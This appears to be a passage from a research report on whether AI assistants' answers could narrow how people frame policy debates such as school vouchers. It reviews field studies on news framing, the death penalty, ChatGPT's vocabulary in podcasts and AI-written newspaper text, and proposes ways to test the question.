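|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| Read the standard answer and dropped some of their own considerations | 4 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Read the standard answer and kept their own considerations | 4.6 | 8.8 | 16 |
| Read answers that varied between people | 4 | 20 | 32 |

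People average four considerations each whether they replace their own with those in the standard answer or read varied answers, although the effects on the group are very different. The effective number is also an imperfect measure. It falls to 8.8 even when nobody has dropped an unlisted consideration, because the listed ones make up a larger share of the total. A careful trial would therefore report both the effective number and how many people still raised each unlisted consideration.

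That second measure doesn't need a huge sample if a researcher counts how many of the 16 unlisted considerations each person raises. If the average is 1.6 without the answer and 1 after reading it, 160 people per group should easily be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall from 16 to 10 people in 160 for a single consideration, such as the legal rights of disabled pupils, would take more than 800 people per group.

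The effective number takes slightly more work to test because each group yields only one value. The researcher could randomly reshuffle people between the groups a few thousand times and count how often the difference was at least as large as the observed one. To avoid the problem with prepared lists, the researcher would also need to build the list of considerations from what participants wrote, using coders who did not know what each participant had read.

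## Field evidence on how shared sources shape public debate

A trial can show that people who read the same answer go on to list the same considerations about vouchers. Public debate also includes people who never read the answer, and court rulings, campaigns and scandals affect it. Field studies cover all of this, but they are harder to interpret because when many people start to frame an issue the same way, they may be reacting to the same event rather than the same source.

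### A trial with real news outlets

King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided this problem in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* by randomizing when real news articles appeared. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which joined the main trial. In each round, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or education policy, and a group of two to five outlets agreed on a specific subject within it. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly selected one for the outlets to publish their articles. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual.

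Over 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016, publication increased the number of Twitter posts about the policy area by 19.4 percent on the first day. The effect faded to about zero by the sixth day. Over the whole week, publication added about 13,000 posts, 10.4 percent more than usual. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, as did people in different regions. A scandal or a party campaign was as likely to fall in one week as in the other, so events and party strategy can't explain the result.

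The trial mainly measured which topics people discussed, rather than how they framed them. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the side the articles favored, but that shift doesn't show whether people framed the issue in similar ways. If the articles had been about school vouchers, the extra posts could all have been about parental choice or raised a dozen different concerns.

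The result is compatible with either a loss or a gain in variety. Suppose ten frames are equally common in a policy area. If all of the extra posts use one of them, the effective number of frames falls from 10 to 9.3 for that week. If they all use a new, eleventh frame, it rises to 11.

An assistant also has less power than a news outlet to choose the subject, because it mostly answers questions people have already thought to ask, while outlets can put the same issue in front of many people in the same week. The trial is therefore good evidence that a few shared sources can change what people in a country talk about, but only indirect evidence about AI answers.

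### Smoking bans across the states

How an issue is defined in one place can depend on what has happened elsewhere. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018) studied this with 52,675 newspaper paragraphs about smoking bans, published in 49 states between 1996 and 2013. They sorted the text into 12 topics using a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. They used earlier research on the spread of 187 policies to identify which states each state tends to follow.

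As more of those states adopted smoking bans, newspapers wrote relatively less about bars and restaurants and more about casinos and enforcement. Gilardi and colleagues interpret this as learning. Opponents had warned that bans would ruin bars and restaurants, and the warning became less persuasive when businesses in other states survived. Several studies found that casinos lost money, and that topic became more common. The two main arguments of principle, freedom and health, kept about the same share of the debate.

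The framing also became more complex. Once more than half of the states that a given state follows had adopted bans, its newspapers were more likely to discuss together topics they had previously covered separately. Other states' experience seems to have broadened this debate, even though newspapers in many states were learning the same facts.

The researchers controlled for the national trend over time, each newspaper's political slant, and each state's share of smokers, governing party, and any existing ban. These controls reduce but don't rule out the chance that events or party politics explain the pattern. An advocacy group that took the same talking points to several related states could also have produced a similar pattern. Gilardi and colleagues make no causal claim. They also studied how adopted policies predict frames, so their results don't show newspapers in one state picking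 up frames from newspapers in another.

The study suggests a harmless explanation for some future convergence. If several states run voucher programs for long enough, people may stop arguing about whether private schools raise test scores because they can look at the results. Their framing would then become more alike because they had learned something, but researchers who found the change could easily attribute it to AI by mistake.

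### Innocence and the death penalty

The American death penalty debate is a useful test of whether an established framing lasts. In *The Decline of the Death Penalty*, Baumgartner, Linn and Boydstun (2009) analyzed summaries of all 3,939 stories that the *New York Times* indexed under capital punishment from 1960 to 2005. They recorded which of 65 arguments each summary contained and grouped the arguments into seven themes.

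For most of this period, constitutionality was the most common theme, with 1,467 stories, and morality was also prominent. Fairness hardly appeared before the 1980s, but it featured in more than half of the paper's 235 death penalty stories in 2000. Much of this growth came from the "innocence frame", which shifts attention from whether the state may execute murderers to whether the courts can avoid executing the wrong people. That question can trouble even people who believe murderers deserve to die.

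So framings that look permanent can change quickly. In this case, a new frame displaced two established ones within a few years, even though many people have deep moral convictions about the issue.

Lawyers and journalists had been working on wrongful convictions since the 1970s, and universities had set up legal clinics to investigate them, but the innocence frame took hold only in the mid-1990s. A balanced summary of the debate in 1985 would probably have left innocence out. The frame also depended on people investigating individual cases, and Shapiro observes in a review of the researchers' book that newsroom cuts have left journalists less able to do this.

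### What explains the rise of innocence

*The Shifting Terms of Debate*, a longer account from the same project, tests whether the 2000 presidential campaign was a common cause of the surge in coverage. George W. Bush, one of the candidates, had presided over many executions as governor of Texas, but only 12 percent of the *Times* stories that year mentioned the election. A small group of journalists can't account for the surge either, because the eight most prolific reporters wrote only 57 of the 235 stories.

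Other events are harder to rule out as causes. Illinois's governor, a former supporter of the death penalty, halted executions in 2000. Courts also exonerated more prisoners, an average of 6.7 a year from 1999 to 2006, up from about three a year before. The researchers note that coverage grew much faster than exonerations, from an average of three stories per exonerated prisoner in the earlier part of the period to 40 in the later part. They conclude that many factors reinforced one another and that nobody can identify a single cause.

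They do control for homicides, public opinion and exonerations when they test separately whether coverage affected the number of death sentences. Between 1992 and 2000, the balance of stories moved by 141 toward opposition, and they estimate that this eventually led to about 93 fewer death sentences in total. But the coders counted a report of a lost appeal as favoring the death penalty and a report of a halt to executions as opposing it, so the measure of coverage partly reflects what courts and politicians did. The estimate is also smaller and less certain in the models that begin in 1973.

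The case also shows how the choice of frame can favor one side. Among stories with a clear leaning, those about morality were split almost evenly, while 81 percent of those about fairness leaned against the death penalty. An assistant could give both sides equal space on whether courts convict innocent people and still help opponents of the death penalty by focusing on that question.

### How alike framing was before AI

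The argument also requires an estimate of how much variety there was to lose, and the death penalty study allows a rough one. Baumgartner and colleagues report the number of stories with a clear leaning that used each theme: 1,200 on constitutionality, 920 on fairness, 525 on morality, 195 on methods of execution, 176 on whether the penalty works, 91 on international comparisons and 15 on cost. These counts give an effective number of about 3.7 themes out of seven. They pool 45 years of coverage, so a typical year was probably less varied.

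The result depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the debate. The fairness theme alone contained 19 categories of argument, including racism, bad lawyers and the execution of juveniles, and their effective number was about 11. A debate can therefore look concentrated when a researcher counts themes, even if the arguments within them are varied. Any comparison of framing before and after AI would have to count either themes or arguments both times.

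According to *The Shifting Terms of Debate*, the yearly number of innocence stories in the *Times* had a correlation of about 0.9 with the average in other major papers. Even the *Houston Chronicle*, published in the county that sends the most prisoners to America's busiest execution chamber, ranked fourth of the ten papers compared. The papers' attention rose and fell together, but they could have been responding to the same exonerations without copying one another.

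Copying was nevertheless common. In *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2020), Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud tracked everything that French news media published online in 2013. Only about a third of the content was original, and outlets often reproduced a story within minutes. The researchers could trace passages from one outlet to another, which makes it much less likely that a common cause explains the similarity. Outlets that print the same passage give their readers the same frame. Answers from an AI assistant that paraphrases a wire report may be no more uniform than the websites that pasted it.

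Local television offers a cleaner test because one owner can change what many stations broadcast. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017. After the purchase, the stations covered national politics more and local politics less, and their coverage moved to the right. The study compared them with other stations in the same local markets, whose viewers had experienced the same events, so news and party campaigns are unlikely to explain the difference. In 2018, anchors at dozens of Sinclair stations read nearly the same script about false news. But the study measured topics and slant, so it doesn't show how many frames viewers lost.

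Political parties had their own shared language too. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2019), Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Matt Taddy examined speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016. A speaker's party became much easier to tell from her choice of phrases after the early 1990s. They link this change to more deliberate party messaging, so party strategy is a likely cause of the pattern rather than a confounder. The parties' language grew further apart, though members of one party may still have used many different arguments.

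These studies make it unlikely that most national debates had ten equally common frames before chatbots arrived. The 3.7 themes in the *Times* are close to this report's earlier rough estimate of three viewpoints, which was based on surveys of American opinion. In these debates, an assistant that adds one neglected consideration to the usual list could increase variety. Local and personal concerns, such as a long bus ride or the legal rights of a disabled child, seldom appeared in national news, and nobody has measured how varied they were.

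### ChatGPT's vocabulary in human speech

The best field evidence that people pick up anything from AI concerns single words. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such words in 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing because people who write with ChatGPT may send its words without adopting them.

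The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table compares actual use with that estimate.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
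| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All subjects | +9% | −35% |

The rise was clearest in science and technology, but small and uncertain across podcasts on all subjects. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release. Speakers kept using other words for longer, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase".

A common cause is unlikely, because the words ChatGPT favored most also tended to increase most in use, which a general change in vocabulary would not explain. The researchers also repeated the analysis with 28 earlier starting dates whose follow-up periods ended before ChatGPT's release, and found no comparable rise. Some speakers may have picked up the words from colleagues or AI-written text rather than directly from ChatGPT, but this would still spread ChatGPT's language.

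An experiment with 496 people supports this explanation. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". They then spent three minutes on unrelated tasks and described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Because participants were randomly assigned a synonym, this difference must come from the chatbot, though it was measured after only a short delay.

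*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found similar changes in more than 30,000 machine-learning papers and 1,000 conference talks, where words such as "significant" became more common. This evidence is weaker because speakers often prepare their talks in writing, possibly with AI, and machine-learning researchers are not typical AI users.

Use of "delve" later fell, starting around the time OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, to free users and when more people had begun to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing. A model that used "delve" less often could explain a return to normal, but use fell well below normal, so some speakers were probably avoiding the word. People might similarly avoid a stock account of the voucher debate if they recognized it as an AI's, but a selection of considerations is much harder to spot than an unusual verb.

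### Why shared words don't establish shared frames

People can replace "explore" with "delve into" without changing what they think. The rural parent could use the new phrase when she writes about school bus routes and still see vouchers as a subsidy for the suburbs. But taking her main frame from an AI answer would mean giving her own concern less weight.

Users also encounter a word like "delve" more often than a frame on a single issue. ChatGPT could use "delve" in answers about history, software or gardening, so a regular user would have seen it many times. The same user would see ChatGPT's account of vouchers only when asking about vouchers, which may be once a year or never. The spread of a word therefore gives little indication of how far a frame on one issue would spread.

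Some political terms, such as "death tax", carry a frame, but most of the words in the podcast study have no political content. A frame can also spread without a change in vocabulary, because people can express the same consideration in their own words.

The podcast study does support one step in the argument by showing that people can absorb something from an assistant and use it later in conversation, without copying text and apparently without meaning to. It doesn't show whether people pick up considerations in the same way.

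### AI-written text in newspapers

AI can also enter public debate directly, when journalists and commentators publish text it wrote. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran an AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published between June and September 2025. The detector labeled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and another 4 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing.

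Much of this text has little to do with political argument. The detector's average estimated likelihood of AI writing was highest for weather articles, at 27.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for crime, law and justice. Small papers also used AI more than large ones. The detector found AI text in 1.7 percent of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000.

Opinion pages are more relevant because readers look to them for arguments. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector found AI text in 4.5 percent of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles from the same period. Senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates were among the writers. The researchers also checked 200 AI-flagged articles from the wider newspaper sample by hand and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI, so readers would rarely have known.

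Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the detector, but an independent test put the detector's false alarm rate at 0.08 percent, far too low to account for these results. The detector identifies who probably wrote the sentences, but not who thought of the argument. Among the 44,803 opinion pieces published since August 2022, nearly nine out of ten of those with AI text mixed it with human writing. A senator who chose her own argument and asked a chatbot to improve the prose could get the same label as one who asked it for three reasons to oppose a bill.

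Even the second kind of use would have had a small effect at this scale. If ten frames were equally common in opinion pieces, and 4.5 percent of the pieces then took their frames from the same three-frame template, the effective number of frames would fall from 10 to 9.95. The audit found AI use rising over time, so the 2025 figures may already be too low. A widely read column could also influence debate more than its share of published pieces suggests.

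Russell and colleagues describe what newspapers published and make no claim about its effect on readers. To find an effect on framing, researchers would have to count arguments instead of detecting AI-written sentences. Kim and colleagues counted arguments in their 2026 comparison of human and AI essays, but their human essays mostly predated chatbots, and they did not ask whether people's arguments had since become more alike.

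The death penalty researchers' method would suit that question. A team could list the arguments people make about vouchers and count them in letters to newspapers and comments at school board meetings, before and after AI answers became common. Google introduced AI summaries in different countries at different times, so the team could separate the effect of AI from the effect of events by testing whether arguments about the same international issue narrowed first where the summaries arrived first. The team could also compare arguments that assistants usually list with equally old ones that they usually omit. News about schools could make both kinds more common, but if AI is responsible, the listed arguments should become more common relative to the omitted ones after the summaries arrive.

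An AI company could run a stronger test by copying the design of the newspaper trial. In randomly chosen weeks, its assistant could include the rights of disabled pupils in every answer about vouchers, and researchers could count how often people raised those rights in public. A court ruling or a campaign might also prompt people to raise them in any one week, but such events would even out over many weeks.
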